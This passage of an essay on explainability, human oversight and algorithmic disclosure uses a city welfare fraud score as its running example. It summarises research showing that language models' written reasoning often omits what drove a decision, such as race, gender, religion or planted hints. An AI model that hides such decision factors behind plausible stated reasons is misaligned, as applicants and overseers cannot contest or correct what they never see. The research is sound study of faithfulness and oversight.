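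Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make a similar argument about explanations that rely on a second, approximate model. If that model were completely faithful to the original, they argue, the original would no longer be a black box, so any such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes.

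These arguments work against explanations that imitate the model, but less well against a counterfactual the company has checked by running the model. That counterfactual is certain to be true, though it covers only one change to one file. Amsterdam's Smart Check didn't need an imitation either, because the contributions it displayed for each fact were the actual steps of its calculation.

Interpretable models can also reduce clerical mistakes if they use fewer facts. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin points out that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all assessments will contain an error. At the same rate, about 45% of the city's files would have an error among their sixty facts. A points table that used only moves and late forms would reduce that to about 2%, and the woman could check both entries herself.

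Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are necessarily less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Krishna and colleagues, for instance, write that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy. Rudin's claim is mainly about tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful facts, like the city's household records. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well on properly prepared data of this kind. Her best-known example is a three-rule model that used only age and the number of past crimes and predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

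She also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On the same data, the accuracy of different methods varied by 1% at most. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data. If the city's staff could see that late forms raised the fraud score, they might similarly realize that investigators had treated lateness as bad faith.

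This evidence makes a large loss of accuracy less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Reoffending is hard to predict with any method, so a complex model has little opportunity to do better than a simple one. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes uses might need a black box, although she had not come across any. Newer methods for tabular data may have changed the comparison since she wrote, but the 2022 study of public-policy models that Cofone and Strandburg cite is more recent and supports her.

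The city can ask the company to train both kinds of model and compare them on files that neither has seen, without settling the general question. A difference of one percentage point could affect 500 of its 50,000 households every month, which isn't trivial. But the complex model might do better partly because it better predicts what suspicious investigators write down, so the test files should include some randomly chosen households.

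A company that charges for each prediction has reason to resist this comparison because, as Rudin notes, it could lose its profits if customers could do the calculation on paper. Buyers may also overlook the limits of interpretability. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so a caseworker might find a points table with sixty rows too complicated even if it were published in full.

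### Language models that write their own reasons

An office could use a language model that reads the whole file and writes a recommendation with reasons instead of giving a score. Developers often have such models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before answering. Many recent models write this reasoning at length in a separate text that users may never see.

A language model produces the reasons for its decision in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that they include what determined the decision. The caseworker may still read them as she would a colleague's memo. Researchers can test whether the reasons leave something out by changing one detail in a file. If the decision changes, a complete explanation should mention that detail.

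In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told language models to screen job applicants and decide whom to interview. They changed the names so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or a White candidate, or from a woman or a man. All of the prompts warned against bias. In a simple setting, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favoring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

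The written reasons didn't reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three commercial models for keywords and had another model review it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the reasoning contained no acknowledgment of either.

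Asking a model for reasons can still affect its decisions. With one company's description in the prompt, the commercial models were biased when they answered only yes or no, but not when they had to reason first. Adding an instruction to be highly selective brought the bias back. An office that tested its system without that instruction could have concluded that written reasoning had removed the bias.

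Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden factors in models' decisions without deciding in advance what those factors might be. They had one language model read job, loan and university applications and suggest details that could affect a decision. Their program created two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, and gave both to the model being tested. The program reported a hidden factor if the detail significantly shifted decisions in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases in which the decision changed.

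In tests of seven models on hiring decisions, five favored women and five favored candidates with names or other details associated with Black people, usually by 3 to 5 percentage points. In lending, some models favored applicants who wrote formally or seemed to speak better English. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when applicants belonged to a minority religion, but its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which this detail changed the decision. For one pair of otherwise identical applications, one explanation was that the applicant's debts were too high, and the other was that good credit outweighed the same debts. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have seen an ordinary financial reason.

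These results warrant some caution. Arcuschin and colleagues used language models, which sometimes make mistakes, to write the altered applications and to judge whether the reasoning cited a detail. For about a third of the reported effects, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The models also openly discussed many other details that affected their decisions, such as how close a candidate lived to the job. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and gender far more often than the other models, but it sometimes called them irrelevant and sometimes used them as an argument for admission, so a model that mentions race isn't necessarily fairer than one that doesn't.

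The direction of the bias can also change between models, so an office can't correct for it just once. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black applicants by at most about 3 percentage points, whereas earlier bias had favored White applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, while the newer models favored women or neither.

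### How much written reasons reveal

Hiring tests mostly look for the influence of race and gender, which developers may have trained models not to bring up. Researchers can test other influences with quiz questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as the supposed opinion of a professor or a supposedly leaked answer. When the hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The share depended more on the type of model and how its developer had trained it than on its size.

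A model's final answer may leave out part of the reasoning behind it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both the separate reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. An office that shows its caseworkers only the final answer may thus hide the most useful part of the record.

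Counting words is a rough method. The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so a word like "source" or "pattern" is more likely to appear in it by chance. The search also misses paraphrased hints, and some of the models may have given the same wrong answer without a hint. But the differences between models are too large to ignore. The hint appeared only in the separate reasoning in 94.7% of one model's cases and 19.6% of another's.

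Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests of this kind confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since a short text can't include everything that affected an answer. They took reasoning that had failed a hint test and ran other tests on it, one of which replaced it with three dots. If this changed the answer, the reasoning must have helped produce the original one. Depending on the model and the test, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test passed another one.

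They also had models answer the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentioned it reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the two others. More attempts hardly raised that chance when the hint was hidden in the formatting or in technical labels. Their objection is fair to the models, but it does little to help a job applicant. She receives one set of reasons, and if it omits the detail that kept her from getting an interview, she can't contest that detail, whether the omission makes the reasons unfaithful or only incomplete.

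The best evidence in favor of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two employees who might leave their company, and used five other language models as observers. The measure of success was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

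(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation reduces their errors by 20% (0.04/0.20). Across the 18 models, the reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own decisions also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decisions, which would be surprising if models just made up something plausible.

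But about 5 to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle kill four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it intervened. Such cases were not typical. In predictions of people's income, explanations were most often misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, and no more often than usual when race or sex did.

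Mayne and colleagues' results are compatible with the hiring experiments. An explanation that mentions experience and qualifications can help an observer predict most hiring decisions even if the applicant's name determines 4% of them. An explanation that predicts well on average is of little use to the applicants in that 4%, but more useful to a manager who wants to know roughly what the system looks for.

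Another way to test a stated reason is to fix the problem it names and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small language models choose between possible answers to quiz questions and explain what was missing from an answer they had rejected. He then added the missing fact. In one group of three models, this made them switch to the rejected answer more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but he couldn't confirm the effect in a second group. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the text already contained the fact the model called missing. The candidates in this study were films and people in quiz questions, but an employer could run the same test by adding the missing qualification to a rejected résumé.

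*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models' explanations of themselves reflect real introspection, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit these explanations. Anthropic had no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, according to the model's documentation, as quoted by Mayne and colleagues.

An office can partly avoid this problem by testing decisions instead of reading the reasons given for them. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend changing one fact in a file and running it again. This test also works for a language model, but the office has to think of the right detail to change. It also needs enough files, because a difference of 3 percentage points can't be detected in a single case.

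## Do overseers who are shown more catch more errors?

Even an explanation that matches the model exactly is useful to the caseworker only if it helps her tell wrong flags from correct ones. She can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong flag, which researchers call overreliance, and dismissing a correct one, which they call underreliance. Some explanations make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. If most of the advice is right, their accuracy goes up even though they catch fewer errors. A study of oversight therefore has to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

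### When people can read the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. One version used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used all eight. Some participants could read the formula and its weights, while others saw a black box. The model was a weighted sum, so the visible formula was the actual calculation, as Rudin recommends, and couldn't misrepresent it.

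The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that worked without a model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model assessed twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

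Participants who could read the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they didn't follow it significantly more closely than other participants did on the ordinary apartments, even though it was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could read a formula (the two-fact and eight-fact groups taken together) corrected the model less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave nearly the same results.

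The researchers suspect information overload. Someone busy with the weights for bathrooms and floor area may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms is unusual. If so, a points table on the caseworker's screen could distract her from the file, where she would find the evidence of a mistake. But she may do better than the participants, who were members of the public recruited online and had nothing at stake in the prices.

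### More agreement without better judgment

A newer experiment shows how a richer display can improve decisions without helping people find errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. The model had assessed each car from the photos alone, from the technical specifications alone and from both together. Three car experts had independently decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the model's overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

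Each participant saw one of four displays. The table gives the results, with some percentages calculated from the published shares of all decisions.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Made the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall, photo and specification verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
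| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Across all four groups, participants correctly overrode the AI in 9.7% of their decisions. The AI was wrong in 25%, so they caught about 39% (9.7/25) of its errors. They also rejected correct advice in 20.8% of their decisions, which is about 28% (20.8/75) of the cases where the AI was right. Overall, they made the right decision about 64% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the car.

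Explanations raised the share of right decisions by about three percentage points, which was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They didn't become measurably better at rejecting wrong advice. People who saw the separate photo and specification verdicts overrode wrong advice less often, in 35.8% of cases compared with 41.9% for those who didn't.

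Seeing the separate verdicts led participants to catch fewer of the AI's errors because they found it reassuring when the photo and specification verdicts agreed. On those listings, the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. But agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether the verdicts agreed or not. All three verdicts also came from the same language model, which could repeat a mistake. When the photo and specification verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. In a real system, disagreement might be a useful warning, and people might start to heed it if they learned how their past decisions had turned out, which these participants did not.

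The richer displays improved overall accuracy only because the AI was right more often than the participants. By contrast, most of the fraud score's flags were wrong, since investigators found fraud in only 150 of the 600 flagged households. If caseworkers treated correct and wrong flags as the car buyers treated correct and wrong advice, then with the plainest display they would confirm 102 of the 150 correct flags and dismiss 197 of the 450 wrong ones. With the richest display, they would confirm 116 and dismiss only 159. The city would catch 14 more frauds but investigate 38 more honest families. Real caseworkers would behave somewhat differently, but a display that makes them agree more often with a bad score is likely to do harm.

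### Telling overseers that a system is biased

Explanations might be more useful if overseers knew what to look for. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

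About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both. The researchers told people which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, based on weights from LIME.

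The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided without a system somewhat favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair system. The generic system, which strongly favored men, led the professionals to discriminate against women and against Italians. The fair system didn't remove bias by nationality, partly because the professionals kept acting on their own preferences.

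Automation bias doesn't explain this well, because the professionals often ignored both systems. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion. But advice that people follow only occasionally can still shift their decisions overall.

The professionals also had a reason to accept discriminatory advice, since most of them would have earned more by always following either system. In later interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Although they were warned that the system might discriminate, nobody told them to put fairness before performance.

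The experiment can't show what the explanations contributed, because everyone who got advice also got an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested advice with and without explanations. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray. The explanations offset about a fifth of the harm, but this difference could have been due to chance.

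*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), a small study of parole decisions, gives a more favorable result. Its participants, 48 Americans with no expertise in parole, decided whether to release candidates whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers had rearranged the data so that race and sex had no connection with reoffending. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations and 32 with recommendations and a chart showing how biased the AI was, which group it disadvantaged and which facts contributed to the bias. The researchers had made up the recommendations and charts to control what participants saw.

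Participants' decisions were fairer by most measures when they had the charts. The average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and White candidates was 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. The differences between men and women followed the same pattern. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants agreed with the AI about as often with the charts as without them. They rated the tool's usability at 65 out of 100 with the charts and 73 without.

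However, the racial gap may have declined mostly because the number of decisions differed between conditions. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap, regardless of which group it favored, so random mistakes didn't cancel out. Someone who is 60% accurate for both races will often get three of four Black candidates right but only two of four White ones, or the reverse, which counts as a gap of 25 points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that the added variability was non-significant in a simulation run before the study. Still, the observed gaps are so close to those expected by chance that researchers should repeat the study with the same number of decisions in each condition.

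### What helps people catch mistakes

Reviews find that explanations and similar aids have mixed effects. A meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite found that AI advice improved people's performance, but that adding explanations didn't improve it further. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong. It reports that the aids tested had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices and are therefore weak evidence about trained caseworkers.

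Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) studied the broader question of whether people and AI perform better together than either does alone. In their meta-analysis of 106 experiments, the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out that combinations lost performance in decision tasks and gained in creative ones. Combinations also lost performance when the AI was better than the people, but gained when it was not.

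The meta-analysis compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone, so Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow from these results. A strong model with a mediocre reviewer can do worse than the same model alone and still do better than a weak model with a good reviewer. In the used-car experiment, which fits the general finding, people with advice were right 64% of the time and the AI alone 75%.

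More recent research suggests that this problem remains with newer models and a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception, among other things. The AI was right 68.9% of the time. Passing questions to people when measures of confidence suggested that they would do better raised accuracy to only 69.3%. Only 8.9% of all the questions were ones that the AI got wrong and people got right, so even perfect allocation could have raised accuracy by no more than 8.9 percentage points.

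Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong.

Another method worked better on some tasks. The AI split each question into parts, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the AI combined the answers. On the questions where the AI was least confident, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for long reading passages and by 10 for factual searches, but it didn't rise for detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a conversation into topics doesn't help people judge whether a speaker is deceptive.

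This fits an idea that Mishra and colleagues take from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld: explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze, for example, may take minutes to find but only seconds to check. The caseworker can check "three moves since March 2024, according to the address register" by looking up the addresses, but she can't check "moves contributed 0.4 to the score" against anything in the file. The first explanation helps her find a wrong record, but it doesn't help her judge whether moving is a sign of fraud.

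People also do better if they think about a case before they see the advice. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model. Those who could read the formula then corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied cognitive forcing, the practice of designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, this reduces overreliance but takes more effort. A caseworker with 600 files might not have time to form her own opinion of each one.

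A warning about unusual cases may take less time. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out apartments with odd layouts, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The city could similarly warn caseworkers when a household is unlike those in the training files, but only when the software can detect the difference.

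### Can a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In passages that Wilson and colleagues quote, he says these rules rest on an unsupported assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Having a human reviewer may appear to satisfy legal and moral principles even if the reviewer catches few mistakes. The rules can then "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" and let agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

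Suppose a council member objects that three-quarters of the city's fraud flags are wrong. The city can reply that a caseworker reviews every flag. But if she catches errors at the same rate as the car buyers, she will still approve about 275 of the 450 wrong flags. When one of those families complains, the city can blame the caseworker, and she can say that she relied on the score. Without the requirement for human review, the council might have rejected the system.

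Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the city instead of the families.

Defenders of human oversight can answer that most failures come from giving reviewers an impossible job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for designing the job properly. An organization has to assign oversight to particular people, train them, give them enough time and make clear who is responsible for what. Overseers must be able to recognize problems and have the power to intervene. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

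Some evidence supports parts of this reply. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for guidance on overriding advice and for feedback on their decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with training and continuous monitoring of outcomes. But professional experience alone didn't solve the problem, and none of these experiments tested training, time, authority and feedback together.

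Gaube and colleagues partly agree with Green. They accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. If the city claims that its caseworkers are an effective safeguard, it can test them on files whose correct answers it already knows. Green's objection would be much weaker if they caught 90% of the wrong flags without dismissing many correct ones. If they caught 39%, the council should assess the fraud score on the assumption that most of its errors will get through.

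### Reviewing a case and reviewing the design

The participants in these experiments could accept or reject the system's advice, but they couldn't change what it predicted, which facts it used or where its threshold was. Like Baum and Laux, Gaube and colleagues distinguish this review of single decisions from oversight of wider patterns, which can lead people to redesign or retrain the system. They also describe a compliance layer, in which officials enforce laws and contracts.

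Information that distracts someone reviewing a case may be what someone reviewing the design needs. In the apartment experiment, the two-fact formula counted bathrooms but not bedrooms. A reviewer with an afternoon to study it might have predicted that it would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, and suggested adding the number of bedrooms. The researchers measured whether people noticed the problem while estimating prices one apartment at a time, and didn't ask anyone to review the formula itself.

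In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals knew that the generic system used gender, which is a value choice, but they could respond only by overriding its advice in individual cases. The researchers, however, could compare decisions by hundreds of people and see that the system had turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. They had also built a version without gender and nationality, and the people who used it didn't discriminate against women, so changing the design did more for women than warning the overseers.

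Most of the experiments also had a correct answer to check against, such as an apartment's sale price or the experts' judgment of a car. No such answer exists for whether a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed fraud. None of these studies gave people a system's target, training records and error rates and asked them to find questionable value choices and propose better ones. Their results are a good reason not to fill the caseworker's screen with explanations, but they don't justify keeping the council from learning what the fraud score predicts.

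## Do disclosure duties reach people who can act on them?

If someone told the council what the fraud score predicts, it could object. Most disclosure laws are instead meant to inform the general public, the person whom the system assessed, or a regulator. Accurate information can go to people who have no use for it and never reach those who could use it.

### New York's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires public disclosure about software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software. The law relies on applicants to avoid employers with biased software, which should push employers toward fairer products.

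The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which one group advances divided by the rate for the group that advances most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

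Nobody can say how many of the employers with missing audits broke the law, because an employer may have no hiring software, consider itself exempt, or have put its audit where nobody finds it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program in much the same way and only one would have to publish an audit, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

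Employers also have a reason to withhold audit results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, while an audit with a low impact ratio could help applicants win a far more expensive discrimination case. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors told them about clients who had paid for an audit and then not published it. Some thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would have impact ratios below 0.8. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. Selective publication would explain the difference, although the researchers couldn't prove it.

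### What the audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. About half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, but the researchers doubt that readers can rely on either low or high ratios.

Most of the audits (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the employer with the 100 men and 100 women also had 50 applicants whose sex it didn't know. If all 50 were women, the rate for women would be 40/150 (27%) if the software rejected them all and 90/150 (60%) if it advanced them all. The employer would publish a ratio of 0.8, but with the men's rate at 50%, the true ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people they had left out. In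 the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% could still be below 0.8.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator. A reader can't learn from such an audit how the software treats applicants.

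Even an audit with complete records may measure the wrong thing. For software that scores applicants, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scored above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

The city has done little to correct any of this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives figures from the Comptroller's audit. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and noticed one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The city had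 received two complaints in two years. Enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have little reason to complain.

New York arguably tested a badly written version of public disclosure. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. A law could also define its scope by what the software does. These changes would mostly help researchers and officials, though. None of the reports that Wright and colleagues read contained enough information for an applicant to decide whether to apply, and people who need a job may apply whatever ratio the audit reports.

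### Registers and their readers

Some governments keep a public register of the algorithms they use, so people don't have to search for this information, but the entries are only as complete as officials make them. *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government, of which about 5% were in the national register. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, although the government required them to publish such records. Both registers have probably grown since. A state audit covered by City & State (2026) pointed out that New York City also depends on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that number doesn't show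 how many are missing.

The EU AI Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Providers will have to decide whether their systems are high-risk before registering them, so the null compliance that Wright and colleagues found in New York could occur in Europe too.

A complete register would still need readers. Kemper and Kolkman concluded in 2019 that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who are able and willing to question it. They drew partly on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and the analytics industry. One model they discuss, the British government's pension simulation Pensim2, has had several outside reviews, including one by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, whose economists build similar models. The fraud score's entry might truthfully state that the company trained it on past investigations.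 Most residents would not question that, but a statistician would ask who had chosen the households to investigate.

Local Law 144's disclosures drew critical scrutiny, though not from the audience the law was written for. Academics and the American Civil Liberties Union compiled the scattered documents into a dataset and exposed their flaws, but they couldn't order an employer to change anything. ProPublica also lacked the power to order changes after its outside test of COMPAS.

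### Explanations for the person affected

The woman with the score of 0.83 is already interested in her case. An explanation might help her contest the flag, but it might also make her less inclined to.

In a 2026 study, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the results on a seven-point scale. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, while emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and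 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers see this as good for the legitimacy of courts. Someone who understands a ruling may see that an appeal is hopeless and avoid the expense. The explanations did not make people docile either, since the average intention to appeal stayed above 4, the middle of the scale. The cases were also imagined, so an appeal cost nothing and nobody had lost anything.

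But the results fit at least as well with a less comfortable interpretation, that explanations discourage appeals without helping people judge whether the ruling was right. A description of how the AI works in general would be the same whether the ruling was right or wrong, so it can't help anyone recognize a mistake in their own case. It still reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the particular recommendation did. A feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, but they can do that even when the ruling they are explaining is wrong.

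For the fraud score, this could harm innocent households. Suppose all 600 flagged households would complain, and a courteous letter persuades one in five not to, whether or not the flag is correct. Because 450 of the flags are wrong, the letter would deter 90 innocent households and 30 that committed fraud. A better experiment would give participants both correct and mistaken rulings. If explanations inform people, they should reduce appeals against the correct rulings but not against the mistaken ones.

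The content of the letter therefore matters more than its effect on trust. Like the caseworker, the woman needs a reason she can check. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is more skeptical of counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have led to a different decision. The EU Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Pamuk accepts that they can help people get what they want from the state, but objects that people can't examine the reasons behind the change the office chooses to name. If a child-protection system told parents that they could keep their child by moving or giving up alcohol, they would have to obey advice they couldn't question. Those who complied would also make the system's predictions more accurate, and the system therefore harder to reform.

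A letter telling a parent "you would not have been flagged if you had moved only once" implies that she should change her behavior, and does not question the rule that counts her moves. Human officials make similar demands, as Pamuk acknowledges, but a parent can argue with a social worker. The objection to such letters is weaker when the parent uses the explanation to correct a record instead of changing her life, but it is strong against the idea that individual letters could replace public debate.

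Pamuk proposes instead that governments justify the whole system in terms the public can understand, including how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for that distribution. The city might have to defend the statement "we investigate three honest families for every fraud we find". Residents could debate that without understanding decision trees.

### Full disclosure to a few

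Pamuk also worries that technical transparency gives power to unelected experts. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, accepts a larger role for specialists. He starts from the position that everyone should see everything, from the training data to the way an office uses the model, and then asks which objections justify disclosing less.

He finds none for simple rankings. A hotel that learns guests' cleanliness ratings count will clean its rooms, which is what the ranking is for. Predictive models are different because people can game their proxies without deserving a better result.

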